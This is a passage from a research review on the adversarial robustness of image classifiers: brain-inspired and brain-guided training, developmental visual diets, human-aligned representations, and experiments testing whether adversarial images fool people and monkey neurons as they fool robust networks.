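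The AutoAttack figures would have led to the wrong conclusion, because they put VOneNet slightly ahead of adversarial training. AutoAttack should be a stronger test than PGD, and it was for the adversarially trained network, but it was much weaker against the networks with noise. According to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), AutoAttack's version for randomised models contains only gradient attacks, so gradient masking can defeat it. The paper also describes randomised ensembles with near-record accuracy under AutoAttack and almost none under attacks designed for them. VOneNet's true accuracy may therefore also be below 9.5%.

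The other rows help show how much the biology matters. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) summarises tests in which altered VOneNets were less robust than the full version but still beat an ordinary network. At the standard budget, changing either the filters or the noise removed almost all robustness to PGD, so VOneNet depends on both. But wavelet filters, which come from mathematics rather than monkey data, did twice as well with plain random noise, so copying V1 is evidently not necessary for this much robustness.

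Later designs also simulate earlier stages of vision. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a simulated retina in front of the V1 layer and reports a further improvement in robustness to common corruptions. These corruptions are not optimised to fool the network, so the improvement does not show that the network would resist an attacker.

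### Learning from brain recordings

A network can also learn to imitate brain activity without a fixed copy of any brain area. In 2022, Dapello, Kar and colleagues took recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition, and trained the corresponding part of their networks to produce similar activity. According to the 2024 survey, this led to high adversarial robustness and human-like patterns of error, even on unfamiliar classes of object.

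Human-like errors would make a model more predictable than high robust accuracy alone would. But a model may make human-like mistakes on ordinary pictures and quite different ones on pictures that an attacker has optimised against it.

Similar work with people has used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) found that co-training with EEG data made models modestly but consistently more robust to adversarial attacks.

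Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. They studied seven regions along the ventral visual stream, the pathway that the brain uses to recognise objects. Their method, neural guidance, has three steps:

1. Collect fMRI responses from one person to 9,841 photographs.
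2. For each region, train a network on 8,859 of these photographs to predict the region's response to a new picture.
3. Train a classifier on 50 ImageNet classes, with a second output that must reproduce the predicted brain response.

The classifier's loss is cross-entropy + α‖n(x) − r(x)‖², where n(x) is the second output, r(x) is the predicted response to picture x, and α sets the guidance strength. Because both outputs use the same internal layers, the brain data also influence how the network classifies.

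Networks guided by later regions were generally more robust. V1 and V2 gave the smallest improvements, V4 a larger one, and the temporal-occipital region (TO) the largest. The order was similar under PGD, AutoAttack and two L2 attacks, and with brain data from three other people. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100. Control networks that learned to reproduce random responses, or the brain's responses to the wrong pictures, did not become more robust, so the improvement depended on information about how the brain responds to each picture.

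The ranking of the regions is less certain because TO also had the cleanest fMRI signal and the most accurate predictor, which Shao and colleagues acknowledge could explain its lead. They compared the guided networks with ordinary networks and with networks trained under stronger weight decay, so the results do not show how close neural guidance comes to adversarial training.

### Why guided networks are more robust

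One proposed explanation is that brain data makes networks robust by changing which spatial frequencies they use. Spatial frequency is how finely a pattern repeats across a picture. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine texture. Earlier work found that people recognise objects mainly through a narrow middle band, the "human channel". Patterns in this band repeat every four to eight pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide, or 28 to 56 times across it. Brain data might teach networks to use this band, or low frequencies, instead of fine texture.

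To test this, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, first attacked the guided networks and their controls with PGD at 4/255. They measured how much of each successful perturbation lay in each frequency band, as a sign of which frequencies the network relied on. Across ten networks, robustness rose with the share of the perturbation in the human channel (rank correlation 0.98). It also rose with the share below 3.5 cycles per picture (0.87) and fell with the share in the highest band, 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81).

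They then trained new networks to use particular frequency bands. During training, each picture had a 30% or 50% chance of being replaced by a version scrambled everywhere outside the chosen band. Scrambling shifts the patterns at each frequency by random amounts but keeps their strength, so they no longer line up to form an object. They trained five networks per condition, each from different random starting weights, and attacked them with PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

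| What the scrambled training pictures preserved | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel only | Lower, and lower still with more scrambled pictures |
| Frequencies below 3.5 cycles only | Similar or slightly higher |
| Mostly low frequencies, with part of the human channel | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some pictures, lowest frequencies in others | Lower |
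| Everything except the human channel | Slightly lower |
| Everything except the lowest frequencies | Lower than without the human channel |

Making networks rely more on the human channel reduced their robustness, despite the correlation of 0.98. Relying on low frequencies improved robustness slightly at best, even though these networks' preferences shifted much further than those of the guided networks. The new networks' internal representations of pictures were also not much more like the brain's. The same caution applies to Hoak and colleagues' benchmarks, because a feature that predicts robustness across existing models may not make a new model robust.

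Shao and colleagues suggest that the guided networks' preference for certain frequencies is a side effect. Their earlier work found that these networks group pictures of the same class more tightly and separate the classes more cleanly, which could make them harder to fool. The 2026 experiments do not test this directly. They also used the training pictures to change the frequency preferences of whole networks, whereas neurons in the same part of the brain prefer many different frequencies.

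People would probably still have trouble foreseeing an attack on a brain-guided network, because it uses much fine detail, which they would not expect to decide what an object is. In all the networks, guided or not, perturbations had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high ones. Guidance changed these proportions only slightly.

### Learning to see as infants do

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, changed the order in which a network sees different kinds of picture. Newborns see blurred, faint and almost colourless images, and their vision improves gradually. Lu and colleagues combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a training schedule. In their main version, each pass through the training pictures represents two months of life and changes the pictures in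 three ways:

- **Acuity:** blur the picture, less and less as the simulated age increases. For vision of 20/600, the blur has a standard deviation of about nine pixels in a 224-pixel picture.
- **Contrast:** remove frequencies whose power falls below a threshold, which drops with age.
- **Colour:** mix the picture with a grey copy of itself, using less grey as colour vision matures.

The contrast threshold is P · β(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1), where P is the power of the strongest frequency, C is contrast sensitivity from 0 to 1, and t is age in months. The main version uses β = 0.0001 and λ = 150. Sensitivity is near zero at birth, so this version removes every frequency with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power.

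The developmentally trained networks relied much more on shape than ordinary ones did. On cue-conflict pictures, a ResNet-50 trained this way on ecoset, a set of 1.5 million pictures, chose the shape in 83% of the cases where it chose either the shape or the texture. The ordinary version chose the shape 34% of the time, and adults did so about 96% of the time.

Lu and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 networks at five strengths. The table shows accuracy at the strongest setting of each gradient attack. The budgets are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

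| Attack | Largest budget | Ordinary training (%) | Developmental training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, L∞ | 0.001 | 17 | 40 |
| PGD, L∞ | 0.001 | 11 | 39 |
| One gradient step, L2 | 0.3 | 13 | 32 |

The gains are large, but the attacks were very weak. The L∞ budget of 0.001 is about 0.26/255, one sixteenth of the usual 4/255, and the L2 budget is a tenth of the usual 3. The developmentally trained network was about 59% accurate on unaltered ecoset pictures. If the attacks used the same pictures, PGD made about a third of its correct answers wrong by changing each pixel value by at most roughly a quarter of a step on the 0–255 scale.

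Lu and colleagues also describe random noise as a black-box attack. Their network was more accurate than adversarially trained networks under several kinds of noise, and about twice as accurate under the strongest impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. But random noise isn't optimised to exploit a network's weaknesses, and adversarially trained networks did well against the gradient attacks. Developmental training took less than a quarter as much computing time, so it may be an attractive way to prepare a model for poor-quality images. Researchers would need to test it under AutoAttack at the usual budgets to compare it with adversarial training as a defence.

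Contrast was the most important factor in both the preference for shape and robustness to the attacks. A network trained with only the contrast changes chose shape 73% of the time, compared with 41% for blur alone. This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that a preference for low frequencies explains little by itself. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports that a similar schedule, which also imitates how scenes change smoothly over time, makes networks trained on videos more robust to image corruptions.

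### Learning from similarity judgements

AligNet uses people's judgements about which things are alike. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) started with an experiment in which people picked the odd one out of three objects. They adjusted a large image model to predict these choices, used it to predict the odd one out in many sets of three ImageNet pictures, and trained other networks to reproduce those predictions.

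Before this training, a standard vision transformer agreed with people's choices among three very different objects 36% of the time, barely better than guessing. Afterwards, all the AligNet models agreed with the majority choice at least 65% of the time, more often than individual people did (62%). The models were also more uncertain about sets of pictures that took people longer to judge.

The robustness tests in the main paper used only natural photographs. In the BREEDS tests, the training and test pictures show different subtypes of the same broad class. ImageNet-A contains photographs that models tend to misclassify but people recognise more easily. AligNet training improved accuracy on both, by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A.

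Nobody altered the ImageNet-A photographs to fool a model, although Muttenthaler and colleagues call them adversarial, as does the technology news site The Decoder in its report on the study. The gains on these photographs therefore show that AligNet models handle unusual pictures better, but they do not show whether the models resist PGD or AutoAttack.

AligNet could still make the wrong label easier to predict. Before alignment, one transformer represented lizards much like some plants and fruits with similar colours or textures, but afterwards it represented them more like other animals. If an attack pushes a picture into a neighbouring class, the aligned network might therefore mistake a lizard for another animal instead of a fruit. Untargeted attacks on the same network before and after alignment would show whether its errors make more sense to people, even if it fails just as often.

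## People tested on adversarial images

The predictability argument assumes that whatever fools a human-like model will also affect people. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) provides the best evidence for this. The researchers used an adversarially trained network to alter photographs so that people chose a preselected wrong category 60% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had no such effect. However, these perturbations were ten times the usual limit for ImageNet, and it took about twice as large a change to mislead people as to mislead a similar network. Other researchers asked people to guess a network's wrong answer, and people beat chance on many images, though often only slightly. Those experiments used only ordinary networks.

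### Changing the category people see

Gaziv and colleagues used four versions of ResNet-50, one trained conventionally and three trained adversarially at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They ran PGD against each network on photographs from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. An untargeted attack pushed each photograph away from its own category, and eight targeted attacks each pushed it towards one of the others.

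The 119 participants worked online. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of the nine labels. People can still recognise objects under random perturbations with an L2 size of up to about 30, so the researchers concentrated on perturbations up to that size. They call these small because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart in L2 distance. But a perturbation of 30 changes each pixel value by about 20/255 when spread evenly over a picture.

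At a budget of 30, untargeted attacks on the network trained at 3 made people give a different category about 90% of the time. Perturbations from the conventional network had very little effect. Someone who recognised nothing and picked one of the nine labels at random would also be wrong 89% of the time, so the 90% figure doesn't show whether people saw other animals or just an unrecognisable image.

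The targeted attacks do show this, since people chose the target category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Perturbations from the conventional network did not make people more likely to choose the target, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target category up to the same limit. People chose the target almost as often when the attack started from arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media (55%), and more often when it started from random noise (70%), perhaps because noise contains no original animal to compete with the target.

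Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the untargeted results, so the effect does not depend on very brief viewing. How the network was trained mattered more. Images made with the network trained at a budget of 1 affected people less than those made with the network trained at 3, and networks trained with an L∞ budget produced much less effective targeted attacks on people than those trained with an L2 budget. Swin-L and many other leading robust classifiers were trained with L∞ budgets, so attacks on them may be less convincing to people.

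### Whether people fail as early as the network

To compare people fairly with a network, Gaziv and colleagues tested the perturbations on a second network of the same type, trained from different random starting weights. Like the participants, this network had not guided the attack. The perturbations typically had to be about twice as large for people to make as many errors as the second network.

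Suppose the second network mislabels half the pictures at a budget of 8 and people do so at 16. Many pictures with budgets between 8 and 16 would then fool the network while people still see the original animal, which makes them ordinary adversarial examples. The gap is probably wider for the network under attack, because PGD can use its exact weights. Even when the most effective network guided the attack, people chose the target more than 10% of the time only once the budget reached about 9, so targeted attacks at the usual ImageNet budget of 3 rarely changed what people saw.

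At the larger budgets, an attacker may not need a network to fool people. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that an attacker with an L2 budget above 20 can mislead people by pasting in another object. If the new part differs from the old as much as two photographs typically do, which is an L2 distance of about 130 over a whole image, a budget of 30 is enough to replace (30/130)², or about 5%, of the picture. In a 224 by 224 image, that is a patch of roughly 52 by 52 pixels, large enough for a small cat beside a dog. Blending in a whole photograph is a weaker comparison because it spreads the same budget over every pixel.

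Gaziv and colleagues note that when perturbations targeted two categories at once, such as frog and bird, the network often combined features of both in a single figure rather than just placing them side by side. A control with pasted objects would show how much this blending adds to the effect on people.

### Steering neurons in monkeys

Recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys suggest why robust networks are good guides. Guo and colleagues measured how far an attack could shift the response of a neural site, meaning the few neurons near one electrode:

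sensitivity = E [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x + δ) − r(x)| ] / σ

Here r is the site's response to a picture and σ is the standard deviation of its responses to unaltered pictures. Dividing by σ makes neurons comparable with units in a network. No one can compute the gradient of a monkey's neurons, so the researchers attacked a stand-in:

1. Fit an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to predict the responses of 21 IT sites.
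2. Run PGD on the fitted network to find perturbations that should change each site's response the most.
3. Show the original and altered pictures to the monkey and record the responses.
4. Refit the network to all the recordings and repeat the next day, for six days in total.

The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50 but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The sites' true sensitivity is probably higher, because the measured effect at a budget of 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days as the stand-in improved, and it might have kept growing.

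An average perturbation of size 4 made a site respond as strongly to pictures from its least preferred category as to those from its most preferred one. At size 10, the response averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category. Some perturbations that changed neurons' responses were almost invisible. When 50 people were asked whether two pictures were identical, they detected perturbations of size 1 with 51% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

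Neurons can therefore change their responses even when people notice nothing. Guo and colleagues suggest that object recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that a group of neurons or a later brain area may correct the errors of single sites. The later experiment with people supports the first explanation for large perturbations but leaves both possible for small ones.

In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to change the responses of a chosen combination of neural sites without disturbing the others. They fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the responses of about ten sites at a time in three monkeys, altered new photographs overnight and tested them the next day. Responses moved in the intended direction by 2.7σ on average, where 4σ covers nearly all of a site's normal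 range. The intended changes were about 2.5 times as large as the unintended ones for single pictures, and almost five times as large after averaging over pictures.

The network consistently predicted a stronger and cleaner effect than the monkeys showed. The fitting step is one likely reason, because the ratio of intended to unintended change still fell to a fifth of its predicted value in a simulation that replaced the monkey's neurons with other units of the same network.

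The altered photographs looked nearly unchanged to the researchers, who suggest that many different activity patterns in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex may correspond to the same percept. If so, changing a monkey's neural activity is weak evidence that the monkey, or a person, would name the object differently.

### Why predicting neurons is not the same as controlling them

*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a robust ResNet-50 with an ordinary one. Both predicted the responses of IT sites to natural photographs about equally well. The researchers then used both networks separately to turn each of ten photographs into a series of 11 versions that should drive a site weakly, strongly or in between.

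In the first monkey, the actual responses correlated with the intended steps at 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one, and in the second monkey at 0.71 and 0.31. The researchers also made pictures that one network predicted would excite a site and the other predicted would suppress it. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the responses to these pictures.

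Later work with more networks supports this. In a conference abstract (*SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*), Wang (2025) reports that, of ten networks tested on five macaques, the adversarially trained ones gave the most consistent control. Pictures made with them changed shapes more, while those made with other networks changed textures. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Prince's group as evidence of the same advantage.

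*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how models that predict equally well can differ so much in how well they control neurons. A fitted model predicts a response as w · x, where x holds the features of a picture and w their weights. To control a neuron, researchers must move the picture along w. If a feature barely varies among natural pictures, as with very fine detail, an error in its weight hardly affects prediction but can move the altered picture in a useless direction.

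In a simple example, feature a has a variance of 100 and feature b has a variance of 0.01. The neuron responds only to a, but the fitted model is a + 2b. On natural pictures, the extra 2b term adds a variance of only 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so the model's predictions are almost perfect. For a move of one unit along w = (1, 2), the model predicts that the response will rise by √5, or 2.24. The neuron's response rises by only 1/√5, or 0.45, a fifth as much, because most of the movement is in b.

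A person who has learned from ordinary photographs how a classifier behaves could have the same problem. Even if they predict its answers to those photographs correctly, they could still be wrong about pictures that an attacker has altered in an unusual way.

### The weaker pull of ordinary adversarial images

Attacks on ordinary networks affect people too, but far less than attacks on robust networks. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues attacked a group of non-robust networks at an L∞ budget of 32/255 and showed people the resulting images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reports that each image was shown for around 70 milliseconds and that accuracy dropped by less than 10%. People were slightly more likely to call a cat a dog if the attack had aimed at "dog". According to Guo and colleagues, this budget allows an L2 size of up to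 48.7, yet attacks on a robust network had a much larger effect at an L2 size of 30.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, first ran a similar test with 38 people. They used the same budget and, as a control, added the perturbation upside down. People chose the attacker's category more often when the perturbation was upright, by an average of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The perturbation may also have hidden useful parts of the object. In a task with cats and dogs and unlimited viewing time, people still made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

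The main experiments removed the time limit and used perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two altered versions of the same picture, for example an omelette, and chose which looked more like a cat. One version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Both showed the omelette, so recognising it could not help participants choose.

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, people picked the version aimed at the named category 52% of the time, which was statistically reliably above the 50% expected by chance. A network that had not guided the attack picked it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the budget, but even at 16/255 they made few mistakes when asked to name the object in a single picture.

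The network's preference for one version of a picture over the other also predicted people's preferences only weakly, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.29 across three experiments. Perturbations from a transformer swayed people more than those from a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to prefer the version whose perturbation had stronger edges.

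The participants were mostly unaware of the influence. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. A person can therefore lean towards the network's answer without being able to say what it is.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people for the answer itself. They told participants that a machine sometimes gives surprising answers to pictures, and asked them to work out which answer it had given. In eight experiments with 1,800 people in total, they used five existing sets of images:

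- **Fooling images** are artificial patterns that a network confidently labels as objects, such as a golden blob that it calls a bagel.
- **Static** images are also artificial, but look like the noise on an untuned television.
- **Altered digits** are handwritten numbers with some pixels changed.
- **Corner patches** add a small patch of noise near the edge of a photograph.
- **Textured objects** are computer-generated 3D objects, such as an orange whose surface makes a network see a power drill.

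Only the last three are adversarial examples in the sense of altered pictures of a recognisable object. The table combines two scoring methods. Zhou and Firestone mainly counted the participants and images that scored above chance. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data to calculate the average share of images on which people gave the machine's answer.

| Images and choice | Chance (%) | Mean agreement (%) | Participants above chance (%) | Images above chance (%) |
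|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling: machine's label or a random one | 50 | 74.2 | 98 | 94 |
| Fooling: machine's first or second choice | 50 | 61.6 | 91 | 71 |
| Fooling: 48 labels | 2.1 | 10.1 | 88 | 79 |
| Fooling: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1 | 10.0 | 90 | 81 |
| Static: match a label to one of eight images | 12.5 | 29.0 | 81 | 100 |
| Altered digits: nine other digits | 11.1 | 16.0 | 89 | 73 |
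| Corner patches: machine's label or a random one | 50 | 73.5 | 87 | 100 |
| Textured objects: machine's label or a random one | 50 | 59.6 | 83 | 78 |

The two scores give very different impressions. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing at random gets one match on average, so two matches count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would score above chance by this method. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the images.

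Agreement also varied greatly between images. In the prediction task with 48 labels, it was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. A few others accounted for much of the remaining agreement, including one that the network labelled a chain-link fence and that looks like one.

The success with corner patches has a similar explanation, since the patches sometimes look like tiny versions of the object the network reports. Altered digits are a harder test because the original number is still clearly visible, and people did only five points better than chance on them.

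### How much depends on the choice of images and labels

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using rough cues such as colour to rule out labels. They showed people ten of the fooling images with four labels each. When the other three labels were drawn at random from the original set, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, where chance was 25%. The researchers then picked alternatives that shared a visible feature with the image. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement fell to 28.5%, although the network had been over 99% confident with 1,000 labels to choose from.

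Changing the images had an equally large effect. For each of the ten labels, the researchers found the fooling images that people thought looked most and least like the object. Networks were equally confident about both. With the same kind of random alternatives, people scored well above chance on the images most like the object and below chance on those least like it.

The researchers also made their own static-like images with a gradient attack on two ordinary networks. Participants saw three at a time and chose the one that best matched a label. They scored at chance overall and did not do significantly better on any single image. People had scored much higher on Zhou and Firestone's static, so two sets of images that look like noise can differ in how well people match them to labels.

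To test whether people can recognise only what many networks have in common, Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People again scored above chance with random alternatives but below chance with similar-looking ones. With the similar-looking alternatives, two randomly chosen networks agreed more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time.

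Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of the objection, so they had people choose between the network's first and second choices. But when a network gives its first choice 99% confidence, its scores for the remaining labels differ very little, so its second choice may not be the label that a person would find most tempting. The above-chance results still stand after the reanalysis, but it shows that they depend heavily on which labels people can rule out.

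### From influence to prediction

Gaziv, Elsayed, Veerabadran and their colleagues asked participants what they saw, or which picture looked more like a cat, so their results are evidence about whether a perturbation shifts people's and networks' responses in the same direction. Most of Zhou and Firestone's experiments provide evidence about whether people can predict a network's answer. Dujmović and colleagues' participants chose the label or picture that fitted best, so their new experiments test agreement with a network more directly than the ability to predict its answer.

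Predicting a machine's label and saying what a picture looks like may be closely related abilities. With 48 labels, people who tried to think like a machine matched it on 10.1% of images, and a separate group who only said what the picture looked like matched it on 10.0%. This suggests that people trying to predict the machine's label mainly consult their own impression of the picture.

That strategy works when an attack on a robust network has changed an image of a dog into one that everyone calls a cat. If people still see a dog, the strategy fails because they give the original label when they go by their own impression.

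All these experiments also made prediction easier than it would be in practice. Zhou and Firestone's participants knew that the machine had given a surprising answer, so they never had to judge whether an image would fool it. They saw the image only after the attack, so they did not have to predict how large a change the attack would need or which part of the picture it would alter.

None of these studies asked people to predict the wrong answers of an adversarially trained or harmonized network. Gaziv and colleagues used robust networks, but their participants named what they saw. The participants who judged disputed images for Reznik and colleagues did the same. The adversarial alignment scores of harmonized networks also don't involve guesses about a network's answer.

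We have some reason to expect people to be better at predicting how robust networks label adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone conjecture that an attack will tend to produce images that resemble its target if the noise is visible, the attack also works on other networks, and the attacked network recognises ordinary objects as well as people do. Large perturbations against robust networks nearly meet the first two conditions. The conjecture gives less reason to expect better predictions at the usual, smaller perturbation budgets. The best-known adversarial example is a picture of a panda with tiny changes to every pixel, which a network labels a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in it, even if "gibbon" were one of the labels they could choose.

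A direct test would use photographs that a robust network labels correctly, including some that it mislabels after an attack at 4/255. Participants would first see the originals and predict which ones the attack will make the network mislabel. They would then see the altered versions and choose the network's answer from several labels that all fit the picture's colours and shapes. Running the same test on an ordinary network and a harmonized one would show whether robust training or harmonization makes the errors easier to predict. Practice might also help, since Zhou and Firestone's participants got better at matching static to labels within eight trials.

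## Robust classifiers and people judging the same disputed images

When two classifiers confidently give the same image different labels, at least one is wrong. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 such images for pairs of leading robust classifiers and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted better. People mostly agreed with each other, but each classifier matched their choices only about half the time on the images that targeted it. Robust classifiers that weren't used to generate the images matched people about two thirds of the time, and the more robust ones did no better. Many of these failures are therefore specific to one model. Attacks computed on one robust model also seldom fool another at the usual ImageNet perturbation limit, though they often do at larger limits.

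### Setting two models against each other

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) introduced a way to find out which networks best predict what people see. It uses images that two models classify in clearly different ways, called controversial stimuli. An ordinary attack assumes that the correct label stays the same while the image changes, which is safe only for small perturbations. Controversial stimuli don't require this assumption, because researchers can generate the images and then ask people to judge them.

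Golan and colleagues started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise this score:

c(x) = min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

Here p_A(a) is the probability that model A gives to class a. For the classes "7" and "3", the score is high only if model A detects a "7" and no "3" while model B detects a "3" and no "7". Each class had a separate probability, so a model could detect several classes in one image, or none.

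The study compared nine models trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and seven trained on CIFAR-10. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 820 images, and another 60 did the same for the CIFAR-10 classes. When the two models disputing an image were both ordinary networks, people usually recognized nothing in it, so both models were wrong.

On CIFAR-10, the two adversarially trained networks predicted people's ratings better than the ordinary networks did. Only a hybrid model that also learns which images are probable did better, and on the controversial images alone, the adversarially trained networks did not differ significantly from it. On MNIST, a network trained with an L2 budget was among the better models, but one trained with an L∞ budget was not. No model on either dataset predicted a person's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

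Reznik and colleagues report that this search often produced unrecognisable images when both models were robust. Such images expose a fault, but they reveal little about how a model distinguishes a lion from a race car, because people see neither in them.

### Searching the inputs of an image generator

Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures that BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, can produce. BigGAN turns a list of 128 random numbers and a choice of class into a picture, and it also accepts a mixture of classes. The search works as follows:

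1. Pick two classifiers and a different target class for each, such as "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second.
2. Draw 22 candidate inputs. Each contains the 128 numbers and two more that set the mixture of the two target classes.
3. Generate a picture from each candidate and run both classifiers on it.
4. Calculate the loss, −log p₁(lion) − log p₂(race car), for each picture.
5. Shift the sampling towards the candidates with the lowest loss and repeat, for up to 500 rounds.

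The loss is low only if both classifiers assign high probabilities to their targets. It is 0.21 if both probabilities are 0.9, but 4.6 if one is 0.99 and the other 0.01. The search needs only the classifiers' outputs, so gradient masking cannot obstruct it.

The four classifiers, ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, were all adversarially trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255 and form six pairs. The targets were four animal and four vehicle classes from ImageNet, which gives 56 ways to assign two different classes to a pair. For each combination of classifier pair and target classes, Reznik and colleagues ran at least eight searches and kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008. All the pictures contained object-like forms, although some were hard to describe.

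### What people chose

Each participant judged 168 pictures, and ten people judged each picture. They chose between the two target labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They had no time limit and did not know that the labels were the answers of two opposing models.

The table shows how often each classifier matched people's choices on the 504 pictures that targeted it. The last column compares how strongly the person and the classifier preferred one label. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.

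| Classifier | Agreement with people (%) | 95% confidence interval | Score including confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3 | 47.3–55.3 | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8 | 46.7–54.8 | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 49.3 | 45.3–53.3 | 0.074 |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6 | 44.5–52.4 | 0.021 |

Participants agreed with the majority of the other nine people who saw the same picture 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply too ambiguous to classify. The classifiers matched people's answers only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time even when all ten people agreed, and 48.0% to 52.6% of the time when participants called their answers certain. The scores that include confidence were significantly above zero only for the two convolutional networks, and even those were low.

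Anyone who predicted that one of these classifiers would give the same answer they did on these images would therefore have done no better than chance, however sure they were of their own answer.

### How much the design determined the result

The four classifiers' agreement with participants had to average 50%. Each participant's answer matches one of the two classifiers that disagree about an image and contradicts the other, so the pair's agreement scores add up to 100%. But the design did not require every classifier to score about 50%, since participants could have agreed with one of them on nearly all its disputed images.

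Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, with enough randomness that they disagreed as much as real people do. That classifier matched the simulated participants 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on the pictures that targeted it. By the same calculation, the other three would have matched them about 38% of the time on average. A classifier that shared people's preferences would therefore have stood out clearly, but none of the four did.

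A simplified example shows why robust training allows such disputes. Suppose pictures lie along a line, with photographs of lions at 0 and of race cars at 10, and robust training fixes the answer within 1 unit of each photograph. A classifier can then switch from "lion" to "race car" anywhere between 1 and 9. If one classifier switches at 3, another at 7, and people at 5, the two classifiers disagree on the pictures between 3 and 7, and each agrees with people on half of them. If the first classifier switched at 5 instead, it would agree with people on every disputed picture.

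The 50% figure does not measure how far a classifier's boundaries lie from people's or how common disputed pictures are. In the example, two classifiers that switch at 4.9 and 5.1 would also each match people on half of the disputed pictures, although they would almost never differ from people on other pictures. The figure does mean that each classifier disagreed with a typical participant on about 250 of the pictures the search found.

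None of this contradicts the classifiers' measured robustness, because the search was not restricted to the small neighbourhoods of photographs that adversarial training covers.

### Robust classifiers that the search did not target

Comparing a classifier with people is somewhat unfair to the classifier, because the images were optimised to fool it and not any particular person. People might have individual weaknesses too, but researchers would need much better access to a person's brain to search for them. People do differ in how they judge images near class boundaries, and *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a way to generate digits that bring out these differences.

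Reznik and colleagues therefore also tested each of the four classifiers on the pictures made with the other three, and ran 17 other robust models from RobustBench on all 1,008 pictures.

| Comparison | Average agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| Four classifiers with people, on pictures that targeted them | 48.6–51.3 |
| The same four with people, on the other pictures | 64.6–72.0 |
| 17 further robust models with people | 67.3 |
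| The 17 models with one another | 67.2 |
| People with one another | 81.3 |

The 17 models' agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, so even the best model agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other. The average gap of 14 percentage points is better evidence of a general difference between robust models and people than the near-chance results are. However, the pictures were chosen to make similar classifiers disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

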